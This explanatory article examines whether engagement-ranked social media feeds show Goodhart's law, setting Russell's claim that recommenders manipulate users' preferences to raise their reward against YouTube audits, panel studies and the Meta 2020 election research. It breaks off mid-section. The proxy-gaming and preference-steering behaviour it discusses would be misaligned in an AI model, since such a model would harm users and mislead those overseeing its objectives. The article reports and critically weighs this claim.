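# Social media feeds, polarization and Goodhart's law: how much disputed harms show about AI that pursues proxies

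## Why are social media feeds cited as an example of Goodhart's law?

A social media feed is the list of posts or videos that a platform such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok or X shows its users. Software called a recommender chooses and orders the items. Most large platforms design their recommenders to predict and raise engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Engagement is much easier to measure than what people would value on reflection or how a feed affects society.

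Under Goodhart's law, a measurable proxy for something people want tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the proxy. Writers on AI risk often cite social media feeds as an example, with engagement as the proxy, content that users value on reflection as the target, and political polarization as the damage. They argue that if fairly simple ranking software has already hurt democracies by maximizing clicks, a far more capable system with a slightly wrong goal could do far worse.

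### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

A platform company may want advertising revenue, contented users and perhaps some civic good, but none of these goals helps software decide which post to show one person at one moment. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023) says platforms therefore fall back on engagement, because they can immediately record what a user does with each post. Early recommender systems asked users for ratings. GroupLens, a 1990s system for the discussion forum Usenet, collected one-keystroke ratings, and Netflix collected stars. But it was hard to get users to rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to clicks and purchases, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, which draws on a 2020 workshop of researchers and platform staff.

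Ranking starts with a pool of candidates, which on Facebook have mostly been updates from friends and followed pages, and on YouTube can be any video. Scoring everything would take too long, so a fast, rough filter first cuts the pool to a few hundred items, though the numbers vary by platform. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X published in 2026, describes a few thousand candidates, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 are shown to the user.

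A machine-learning model then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it, report it and so on. The estimate rests on how similar users behaved toward similar posts. Next, the recommender multiplies each probability by a weight that engineers have set for that action, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

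Posts then appear roughly in order of score, after some adjustments. For example, X lowers the scores of the second and third posts from the same author so that one account does not fill the page.

At least one company, X, has made its formula public. It did so in 2023, when it was called Twitter, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that no major platform had released one before. X still describes its final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. Social Media Today listed weights from the code that X published in August 2026, including 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. X revises the weights often, and Mick's *X AI Algorithm Update* put a like at 0.708 by early December.

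Suppose that a user has three candidate posts, with the invented probabilities below and the August weights in brackets.

| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Repost (1) | Report (−234) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.150 |
| A taunt about the other party | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.323 |
| A local news story | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.120 |

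The taunt's score is 0.02 for likes, plus 0.40 for replies, plus 0.02 for reposts, minus 0.117 for reports. It goes to the top of the feed, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. Almost all of its lead comes from replies, and a furious reply adds as much to the score as a friendly one. The weight on reports is large, but it is multiplied by a tiny probability. A popular calculation that one report cancels 468 likes confuses predicted probabilities with counts. Reports can still change the order. If the chance of a report rose from 1 in 2,000 to 3 in 2,000, the taunt would score 0.089 and drop to last place.

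This problem has occurred in practice on X. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to users seeing "ragebait", because users who replied angrily were shown more of it. His post appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). X responded by raising the reply weight for friends' posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds that the code adds 15 points to the usual 5 when two people follow each other. In the example above, that change would raise the holiday photo's score from 0.15 to 0.30, still just below the taunt's.

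Recommenders predict engagement less precisely than their reputation suggests. Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts they are recommended on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. He attributes the low rate to the difficulty of predicting what individuals will do, and thinks recommenders are powerful mainly across many users, where they are good at finding posts that will spread.

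### Goodhart's remark and its later life

Charles Goodhart was a British economist who worked on monetary policy at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, many central banks began targeting a monetary aggregate, a measure of the amount of money in the economy, to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. Some decline was to be expected after an oil shock and a property crash, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that governments had chosen to control, as he recalls in an account that a central-banking blog reposted under the title *Goodhart's law* (2018).

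At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart turned the observation into a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as an offhand joke, based on limited observation and no deeper theory. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Strathern uses "target" for a measure that someone has begun to optimize. AI safety researchers call that measure the proxy and use "target" for what people wanted all along, which for the central banks was low inflation.

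Even a real correlation can break down when people try to use it for control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines a government that notices a real correlation between sales of wedding rings and births a year or so later. It restricts ring sales, hoping to slow population growth. Couples then marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation disappears.

In Goodhart's own explanation, people controlled through a number change their behaviour because they now have a reason to hit it. Social media feeds provide many examples. Before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and sexualized thumbnail images became ubiquitous, so the company switched to expected watch time. In 2018 Facebook introduced a score called "meaningful social interactions", saying it aimed to show more from friends and family and less from brands and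 media. The score gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. By 2019 the company had found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. But comments kept a high weight, and Narayanan suspects that this fix backfired too, because divisive posts reliably attract comments. He cites a former social media producer for Fox News who described deliberately using divisive posts for this purpose. He also says that outsiders cannot know whether the fix backfired without more internal documents.

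Writers on AI usually mean a broader version of the law, which doesn't require anyone to game the metric. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a metric that at first helps to improve a system, until optimizing it further does nothing or does harm. Clicks fit this description because they separate interesting headlines from dull ones reasonably well, but many of the headlines with the highest click rates disappoint the people who click. Partnership on AI, which explicitly applies Goodhart's law to recommenders, attributes clickbait entirely to the gap between what users click and what they value. How fast such a gap should widen depends mathematically on how the proxy and target are distributed.

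### How the example entered writing on AI risk

The best-known statement of this argument is in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on the control of advanced AI by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell assumes that recommenders typically maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. He thinks such a system does better "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to find out what people like and supply it. A platform can reliably sell clicks from a predictable user, and people with more extreme political views, he writes, tend to be more predictable in their clicking. On his account, the software learns to modify its environment, which is the user's mind, to increase its reward, and this ends up moving people toward the extremes. He lists among the consequences the resurgence of fascism, the dissolution of the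 social contract on which democracies rest, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO, and then asks the reader to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

People repeat the passage partly because it is short and describes how an algorithm too simple to be malicious could cause a catastrophe that newspapers were already reporting. Some readers have doubted that any feed in use at the time worked this way.

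Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon used the same material differently in an essay for effective altruists, people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Their main argument was that fixing recommenders would be good practice for aligning far more general systems. They guessed, with very little confidence, that full success would solve 1 to 10% of that larger problem. They wrote that the most popular recommenders maximize clicks, time spent and daily users, that these are "only weakly correlated with what users care about", and that thousands of engineers and a significant share of the world's computing power go into raising them. They listed political radicalization among the side effects. In 2021, after a reader objected, they added a note conceding that the evidence tying concrete harms to recommenders was weak and speculative, and saying that their main argument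 did not strongly depend on it.

Research on social media has since adopted the language of misalignment. In August 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a paper on the "value misalignment" of X's feed, as 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reported. In *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Stanford's institute for human-centered AI summarized the result as a feed that treats outrage as a sign of interest. This criticism concerns what users want to see, which is a much narrower matter than the end of NATO.

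### What "polarization" means in the studies

Russell wrote about extreme views, but much of the later research measures affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party relative to one's own. Affective polarization can change independently of how far apart people are on the issues, since two voters can agree on taxes and immigration and still loathe each other's parties, or disagree about everything without hostility.

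The usual instrument is the feeling thermometer, on which survey respondents rate each party, or its supporters, from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. The score is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other 20 scores 55. If some months later they give 73 and 12, their score rises to 61, even though they have also cooled slightly toward their own party. Because a change in either rating can raise the score, some researchers report only the rating of the other party.

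Studies often convert such changes into standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary across people, so that effects on different scales can be compared. If the standard deviation is 30 points, an average rise of 6 points is 0.2 standard deviations. A thermometer records the feelings people report in a survey. It does not directly measure extremism, political violence or the health of institutions, which are closer to what Russell had in mind.

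### Five claims in one example

Russell's paragraph reads as a single story, but it contains several assertions that could be true or false separately.

- The optimization claim is that the recommender optimizes engagement. Published formulas bear on it, as do the exceptions: diversity rules, demotions and predicted survey answers, which some platforms mix into the score.
- The divergence claim is that engagement departs from what users want. Testing it requires some other measure of what they want, such as their stated preferences, meaning what they say when asked.
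- The growth claim is that the gap between engagement and what users want widens as optimization strengthens, for example when a recommender picks the best of ten thousand posts instead of the best of ten. This is the part that corresponds most closely to Goodhart's law. A proxy can be mediocre from the start and get no worse.
- The harm claim is that the result is serious social harm, such as polarization.
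- The steering claim is that the system gets its score by changing users, as opposed to finding what they already click on.

A feed's metric can diverge from what users want without causing much social harm, as when clickbait wastes ten seconds. Harm can also occur without divergence. Narayanan points out that people who consume election misinformation may love it, so a feed could damage a democracy while giving its users exactly what they want. A feed could also make partisans angrier simply by serving their existing tastes. That would not be steering in Russell's sense, which requires that the system raise its score by changing the user. Vendrov and Nixon relied on the distinction between harm and divergence in their 2021 correction, which weakened their claim about harm but kept their claim about divergence.

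The disputed studies mainly concern whether feeds cause harm. Outside audits of YouTube test whether its recommender leads people to extreme videos, and researchers ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election to test whether a different feed would change political attitudes. Users' scores on feeling thermometers, which measure how warmly they feel toward political groups, could stay the same even if those users wished their feeds looked entirely different.

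## Does YouTube's recommender lead people to extreme videos?

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's short newspaper essay *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018) did much to make YouTube the standard example of a feed that pulls people toward extremes, and most later studies cite it. Tufekci wrote that the site may be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". During the 2016 US presidential campaign, she had watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies to check quotations for an article, and YouTube then began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened another account, watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and soon received conspiracy theories about secret government agencies and the September 11 attacks. Even videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

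Her explanation was that Google, which owns YouTube, earns more the longer people stay, and that the recommender seemed to promote videos more extreme than the ones people started with because those kept them watching. She compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving sugary, fatty food until its customers' tastes adjust and they want more of it. In her account, viewers change as well as videos, which is close to Russell's claim that feeds change their users. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called her test informal and unscientific, but noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions.

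### Early evidence from comments and channels

Outsiders can see who comments on a YouTube video but not who watches it. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) collected more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. Some channels belonged to large media outlets, and the rest belonged to three political communities, which the researchers ranked by how extreme they were. The mildest was the "Intellectual Dark Web", a group of academics and podcast hosts who discuss contentious subjects such as race and IQ. Next was the "alt-lite", right-wing activists who deny being white supremacists but often entertain related ideas. The most extreme was the alt-right, which is openly white supremacist.

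The team identified people who had commented only on videos from the two milder communities and checked where they commented later. Of those in this group in 2017 whom the team could still track, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, went on to comment on at least one alt-right video. Among people who had commented only on media channels, the rate was less than half as high. Of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018, the team could trace roughly 40% back to a time when they had commented only on videos from the milder communities.

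This is good evidence that part of the alt-right's audience came from milder channels, but it shows little about how they got there. A person can arrive through a recommendation, a link on another website or a guest appearance on a favourite podcast. Commenters are also a small and unusual group. In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) pointed out that the most popular video of Jordan Peterson, a central figure of the Intellectual Dark Web, had 4.7 million views but only about ten thousand comments. They also noted that some people comment to start an argument.

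To test the recommender separately, Ribeiro's team collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who clicks on five of them at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel and following YouTube's suggestions of related channels, the simulated viewer came across an alt-right channel about once in 25 tries. When the viewer followed recommendations of individual videos instead, this happened about once in 2,000 tries. The simulation used no viewing history, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that it is hard to draw significant conclusions from it about the recommender's role in the migration.

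Ledwich and Zaitsev came to the opposite conclusion from similar material. They labelled 816 political channels and recorded each day which videos YouTube recommended to an anonymous visitor alongside those channels' videos. Recommendations from every category of channel led mainly to mainstream and partisan news. Conspiracy channels and channels promoting white identity received almost no traffic from recommendations. About 5.5 million more recommendations led from conspiracy channels to partisan right-wing channels, such as Fox News, than in the other direction. Ledwich and Zaitsev found partial support for one of four popular claims about radicalization, that YouTube recommends more of whatever a person is watching. They concluded that the recommender actively discourages people from visiting extremist content.

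That conclusion was applied to far more people than anonymous visitors. In the blog post *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, McCann argued that the data describe only people who are new to YouTube and have no viewing history, even though a recommender is meant to tailor its suggestions to the individual. YouTube's engineers have described how they use a person's watch history. Ledwich and Zaitsev had written that they did not expect a drastic difference for people with accounts, but they also reported that recommendations became more specific after each video. Tufekci's complaint was about accounts that had already watched videos, so data from accounts without a viewing history cannot test it.

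Most early research implicated the recommender. *Systematic review*, a survey of work on YouTube and problematic content, covers seven studies of pathways to extremist videos, and six of them implicated the recommender. In one study, viewers could get from a video made to counter extremism to an extremist one within two clicks. But a site as large as YouTube will have a short path between almost any two kinds of video, and researchers need to know how many people take it.

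### What people actually watched

Researchers can investigate this with browsing panels, whose members agree to let a company or research team record the web pages they visit. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues used a panel run by the audience-measurement company Nielsen, with 309,813 Americans who had visited YouTube on a desktop computer between January 2016 and December 2019. They gave each video the political label of its channel, combining channel lists by Ribeiro's team and by Ledwich and Zaitsev.

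News made up about 11% of what the panel watched on YouTube, and most of it came from mainstream sources that were centrist or left-leaning. The far-right audience was small, and over the four years its number of viewers fell slightly while its total watch time rose slightly. The researchers divided each person's viewing into sessions, meaning runs of YouTube pages without long gaps. If the recommender led people to increasingly extreme videos, the videos late in a session should have been more extreme than the early ones. Across 8.6 million sessions, the researchers found no such trend, to the left or to the right.

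People who watched far-right videos also tended to visit far-right pages elsewhere on the web. They reached the videos by many routes, and only a fraction of these could plausibly have been recommendations. The audience of "anti-woke" channels, which define themselves mainly by opposition to progressive movements, did grow, both in viewers and in watch time. These viewers often read far-right material off YouTube too, but the team found no clear evidence that the channels were a gateway to the far right.

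The panel's great advantage is that it covers the years Tufekci was writing about. Its main weakness is that it recorded what people watched, not what YouTube offered them. Also, about a fifth of the videos were no longer available when the researchers looked them up, some because YouTube had removed channels such as the conspiracy outlet InfoWars. They had to predict those videos' political categories from what people viewed around the same time, and they treat their main figures as lower bounds.

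In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) studied 1,181 Americans from July to December 2020. Participants installed a browser extension that logged the pages they visited and also saved a copy of each YouTube page, including its recommendations. The researchers recruited extra people who used YouTube often or who had expressed strong resentment of women or of racial minorities in earlier surveys, then weighted the sample to resemble the adult population.

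Only 6.1% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel in those months, and 15.4% watched one from an "alternative" channel, a milder category. About 0.6% of participants, the equivalent of about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of extremist videos. Hostility toward women, measured in 2018, predicted who watched. In the researchers' model, a person with the lowest score on a scale of hostile sexism would watch about five seconds of extremist videos a week, and a person with the highest score would watch about 51 minutes, although the margins of error are very wide.

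Among participants who did not subscribe to any alternative or extremist channel, 3% watched a video from such a channel because of a recommendation. That is a small share, but a similar rate among YouTube's more than 250 million active users in the United States would mean several million people. Few of them would probably have become regular viewers, since non-subscribers who saw at least one extremist video averaged about two seconds of them a week, against nearly 15 minutes for subscribers.

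The recommender did suggest extremist videos to people who were already watching them. On the page of an extremist video, 41% of the recommendations were for other videos from extremist channels. Brendan Nyhan, a co-author of the study, told Dartmouth, his university, that YouTube was still hosting such videos for free and "funneling" them to subscribers. Chen and colleagues add that the people most open to this material may have found it before 2020. If so, earlier recommendations could partly explain their subscriptions.

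### Where the recommendations lead if someone follows them

An audit can isolate the recommender's effect by dictating which videos the viewer clicks. In a 2022 study for the Brookings Institution, Brown and colleagues had real people log into their own accounts, start from an assigned video and click through more than 20 videos by a fixed rule, for instance always choosing the first recommendation. The recommendations therefore reflected people's real viewing histories without being influenced by what they wanted to click during the study. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the study and reports that the politics of the recommended videos correlated modestly with those of the participants. The recommendations also leaned to the centre-right for everyone, including people on the left.

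In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran 100,000 "sock puppets", automated browsers that pose as viewers. Each puppet watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds each, from one of five political categories ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded its YouTube homepage and had it follow the "up next" recommendation, the video that plays automatically, 20 times in a row. They estimated each video's politics on a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), based on which accounts were followed by the people who shared it on Twitter.

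The homepage reflected what a puppet had watched. The top recommendation was a very right video for 65.5% of the very-right puppets, and a very left one for 58% of the very-left puppets. The trail of up-next videos shifted much less. Between its start and its end, the average position of very-right videos shown to very-right puppets moved from +0.77 to +0.79, and the equivalent average for the left moved from −0.75 to −0.79. These averages cover only videos already at the puppet's own end of the scale, so they don't show whether the share of such videos grew. It did grow for very-right puppets, which received 37% more very-right recommendations at the end of the trail than at the start, but there was no comparable rise on the left.

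The researchers also counted recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier studies had put in categories such as "Alt-right", "QAnon" and "Conspiracy". These made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, yet 36% of puppets received at least one. The figures are compatible because something with a 2% chance of happening each time has about a one in three chance of happening at least once in 20 tries. The list of "problematic" channels is broad. It includes socialists and religious conservatives, and Ledwich and Zaitsev's original labelling counts Ben Shapiro, a mainstream commentator, among the religious conservatives, so a recommendation from the list may not have been for a video most people would call extremist.

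Nobody watches YouTube quite as the puppets did, seeing a hundred political videos from a single camp and nothing else, then accepting every suggestion. In *New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm* (Iyer, 2023), Manoel Horta Ribeiro, lead author of the study of commenters, praised the audit's scale but warned that real viewers have agency and do not blindly follow recommendations.

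### Bots that copy a person and then stop

Haroon's puppets show where the recommendations lead, but not what a similar person would have watched by choice. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, including Ribeiro, designed an experiment to supply this comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). They used a newer Nielsen panel, which recorded desktop browsing from October 2021 to December 2022.

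1. The researchers took a sequence of 120 videos that a real person, the "focal user", had watched.
2. Four bots, each logged into a Google account, played the first 60 videos in the same order. They scaled their watching times and pauses to the person's own. YouTube therefore had the same evidence about the tastes of all four.
3. For the next 60 videos, one bot, the control, went on copying the person. Another always clicked the up-next video at the top of the sidebar, the list beside the video that is playing. Another picked at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
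4. The researchers scored the partisanship of every video in the second half and subtracted the score of each recommendation-following bot from the control's. A positive gap means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender served.

They did this for 125 focal users and repeated most runs two or three times, which produced 1,304 sequences. Of the 125 users, 32 had watched almost only centrist news, and the other 93 had watched a lot of far-right news. Only about 1% of the sequences in the panel contained that much far-right viewing, so a random sample would have included almost none. The team classified people by their first 60 videos alone, so whether they kept watching extreme videos in the second half did not affect who was selected.

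All three gaps were positive: 0.029 for up-next videos, 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage. On this scale zero is the political centre, positive scores lie to the right and the standard deviation across videos is 0.08, so the gaps equal roughly 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 standard deviations. They are the constant terms of a regression that also accounts for the videos in the first half. Each extra far-right video there widened the gap by a further 0.002 to 0.003, so the gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers, who picked more extreme videos than YouTube would have picked for them. It was small for centrists.

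The regression also tested for a rabbit hole, in which recommendations become more extreme the longer someone follows them. The coefficient on depth, the number of videos into the second half, was 0.000 for all three rules. The gap between the person and the recommender did not shrink as the bots watched more videos. It would have shrunk if the recommendations had been moving toward the person's level of partisanship or past it. Separate runs with far-left viewers and with bots subscribed to the person's three favourite channels gave similar results.

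In the earlier panel, people who watched a short burst of far-right videos tended to watch more of them afterward, which could mean that the recommender overreacts to the burst. The same design helped test this explanation. After such bursts, the control bots moved further away from the recommendation-following bots, toward more partisan videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues infer that a burst reflects a change in the viewer's tastes and does not cause YouTube to recommend many more such videos.

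In a second experiment, bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 videos and then switched to copying a centrist, to test how long YouTube would keep recommending far-right material. After about 30 centrist videos, the sidebar's recommendations looked like a centrist's. This took no longer when the bots had first watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30. The homepage changed more slowly. Its average recommendation also reached the centre after about 30 videos, but a few far-right recommendations remained even after 90, and they lasted longer when the bots had watched more far-right videos. Someone who wants to stop seeing this material can therefore change their sidebar fairly quickly, but will still see some of it on the homepage.

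The "counterfactual" comparison does not show what people would watch on a YouTube without recommendations. The control bot repeats what a person watched while YouTube was recommending videos to them, and some of those videos were probably recommendations. So the experiment compares a mixture of choosing videos and following recommendations with following recommendations alone. Suppose a sidebar of 30 videos contains one far-right video and a viewer always clicks it. The average recommendation would be moderate and the viewer would look like the source of the extremism, although they might never have found the video without the sidebar. The up-next rule partly addresses this concern, because YouTube's top suggestion was also more moderate than the person's own choices.

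### Why the audits and the panels seem to disagree

Audits that use sock puppets (automated accounts posing as viewers) suggest that YouTube recommends partisan videos to partisans, while panel studies of real viewers suggest that they seek these videos out. Both can be right, because audits measure what the recommender offers, while panels measure what people end up watching, which depends on both the recommendations and what they want to watch.

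To determine whether the recommender makes viewing more extreme, a study also needs to estimate what the same person would have watched without it. Suppose an audit follows 100 recommendations and finds 10 extreme videos. If a person with the same history would have picked 30 extreme videos without recommendations, the recommender makes their viewing less extreme, but if they would have picked two, it makes their viewing more extreme. The audit's count would be 10 in both cases. A panel would record what the person watched but not what YouTube had offered.

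| Study | Who chose the videos | Record of recommendations | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2021 | Real people | None | Early and late videos in a session |
| Chen and colleagues | Real people | Yes | Subscribers and non-subscribers |
| Haroon and colleagues | Software that always accepts "up next" | Yes | Early and late recommendations |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2024 | Software that copies a person, then follows a rule | Yes | A person's own path and the recommended path |

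Haroon's very-right puppets saw a growing share of very-right videos as they went on, whereas the study using counterfactual bots found no effect of depth. The puppets had watched only political videos from one side, while the bots had real, more varied viewing histories. The puppets were also logged out, and the bots' designers found that YouTube responds differently to logged-out browsing. One team scored partisanship by video and the other by channel. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. The bots are the better guide for ordinary viewers because they started from what people really watch.

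No study that measured recommendations after 2019, in either group, found that they lead a typical viewer from mainstream politics to extremism, which is the point that matters most for Tufekci's story. Even Haroon's deliberately one-sided sock puppets moved only a few hundredths of a point along a scale two points long.

### From watching to believing

More extreme recommendations would polarize people only if the videos changed their minds. Liu and colleagues tested whether they do in four experiments with 8,883 Americans, using a copy of YouTube that they controlled. In the first three, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, then returned a week later and watched a video on the issue. After each video, they chose the next from four real YouTube recommendations, watching up to five videos in total, and then they answered the questions again. Half of the participants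 were shown two recommendations on each side of the issue, while the other half were shown three on the side of the video they had just watched and one on the other. The average participant watched for 23 minutes.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their attitudes. They raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. On an index of policy views running from 0 to 1, nearly all of the effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from the third experiment, on the minimum wage, in which slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. The experiments also found no consistent effect on affective polarization.

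These null results are fairly precise. The first three experiments were large enough to reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04. Among conservatives in the gun control experiment, the confidence interval ruled out a shift above 0.04, which is equivalent to 16% of them moving one step on every five-point question. The method could also detect persuasion. Moderates who started with a conservative video ended up with somewhat more conservative views than those who started with a liberal one, at least when slanted recommendations followed.

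But the treatment was mild. Each person made at most four choices, so a change of 6 to 12 percentage points amounts to between a quarter and half of a video, which was unlikely to transform anyone's politics. The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment, giving 1,032 people a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. Growing extremity made no detectable difference, although the side the videos took did influence moderates.

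Liu's team chose its topics partly for ethical reasons, since it could hardly assign people to watch white nationalist videos, Islamic State propaganda or attacks on vaccines, the kinds of video that worried Tufekci. Views on gun control are also unusually firm, and people might be easier to sway on a subject they had never thought about. The researchers say their evidence cannot rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or on a small group of susceptible people.

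A longer study by Haroon and colleagues, which Liu's team describes, followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges led them to watch more balanced news, again with no detectable effect on their attitudes. This is better evidence about the effects of making people's viewing more moderate than about the effects of making it more extreme, because people persuaded by extreme videos may not change back when they stop watching them.

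### The recommender that nobody can audit any more

In 2019, after much criticism, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. The company later claimed that the changes had cut the time people spent watching recommended "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50%, and then by 70% for recommendations from channels that viewers did not subscribe to. Chen and colleagues note that nobody outside the company had checked these figures against data on real viewing.

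Almost all of the detailed evidence on recommendations dates from that year or later. Hosseinmardi's team writes that testing the older recommender would mean recreating YouTube as it was, which is impossible as far as they know. The 2016–2019 panel covers the earlier period and is evidence against the idea that YouTube was drawing a large share of its audience to the far right, but it does not establish whether Tufekci's recommendations were typical of the time. The company's own figures suggest that the older recommender did promote borderline videos, since otherwise changing it could not have halved the time people spent on them.

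YouTube's changes also affect what the audits show about Goodhart's law. A company that finds its recommender promoting harmful videos and adjusts it to promote fewer is no longer simply maximizing engagement. The later audits therefore tested an engagement-based recommender with a correction added. Their reassuring results are evidence that the corrected recommender did not lead most people to extreme videos, but much weaker evidence that ranking for watch time alone would have been harmless.

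The studies also provide little evidence about the rare people for whom the danger may be greatest. In Chen's sample, the equivalent of seven people did most of the extremist viewing. The far-right sequences in the bot experiment came from at most 90 people, and only 17 sequences fell into the most extreme group. If recommendations radicalized one viewer in ten thousand, that would be over 200,000 people on a site with more than two billion users, but neither study would be likely to detect it. There is no evidence that the true rate is anywhere near this, but the studies are too small to rule it out.

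Every audit also takes the existing videos as given. A recommender can make a site more extreme without steering any viewer, if creators learn that extreme videos attract an audience and make more of them. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) argues that extremism on YouTube depends on which videos platforms give people reasons to make, as well as on which videos the recommender shows. Similarly, Ribeiro's team noticed in 2019 that many of the channels in its alt-right group had begun with other subjects. One of the most popular, The Golden One, had started with videos about weightlifting and computer games.

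## What did the 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram find?

Researchers who study YouTube from outside can record its recommendations or build a copy of the site, but they cannot change what the real recommender shows users. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, let academics make such changes on its platforms Facebook and Instagram. During the presidential campaign, the joint team reordered some volunteers' feeds, removed certain kinds of post from others' feeds, and paid other volunteers to stay off the platforms. Several of these changes greatly altered what people saw. None produced a statistically significant change in polarization across its participants as a whole.

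### Who controlled the research

The project began when Meta researchers approached two academics, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who then picked 15 more. According to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the academics proposed and selected the questions and study designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons. The academics registered their analysis plans before they had any data. The lead academic authors made the final decisions about the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block the publication of any result.

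Meta kept the data, however. It paid the research costs and collected the data with NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, as Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, one of the project's papers. The academics never had individual users' raw data on their own computers. Getting it would have meant becoming temporary employees of Meta, as academics who work with social media firms often do, and they had decided to take no money from the company for the project. Instead, they reviewed and approved the code that Meta's staff wrote to process the raw records, and watched over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran analyses. Some of the academics did have other ties to Meta. In the same paper's disclosures, Stroud and Tucker both report research funding from the company, and Stroud also reports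 paid consulting.

Users joined by accepting an invitation shown at the top of their feeds in August or September 2020. They agreed to answer several surveys and share data on their activity. Those in the feed experiments knew that researchers might change what they saw, but not how. They could leave at any time, and could withdraw their data until February 2023, when the team removed the information linking survey answers to individuals. An ethics board at NORC approved the project. The team also adopted a stopping rule, like those used in clinical trials, to end an experiment early if participants' welfare changed much more than expected.

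Few people accepted the invitation to take part in the experiments. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that 14.6 million Facebook users saw the invitation for one experiment and 193,880 (1.3%) consented. The volunteers used Facebook more than most people do, and the researchers weighted the survey results to resemble the wider population of users.

Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, followed the project from June 2020 as its independent observer. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. Wagner concluded in *Science* that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the academics had "independence by permission from Meta" and other researchers should not treat the arrangement as a model. He stood by that conclusion when Hendrix (2023) interviewed him for *Examining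 the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta says in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

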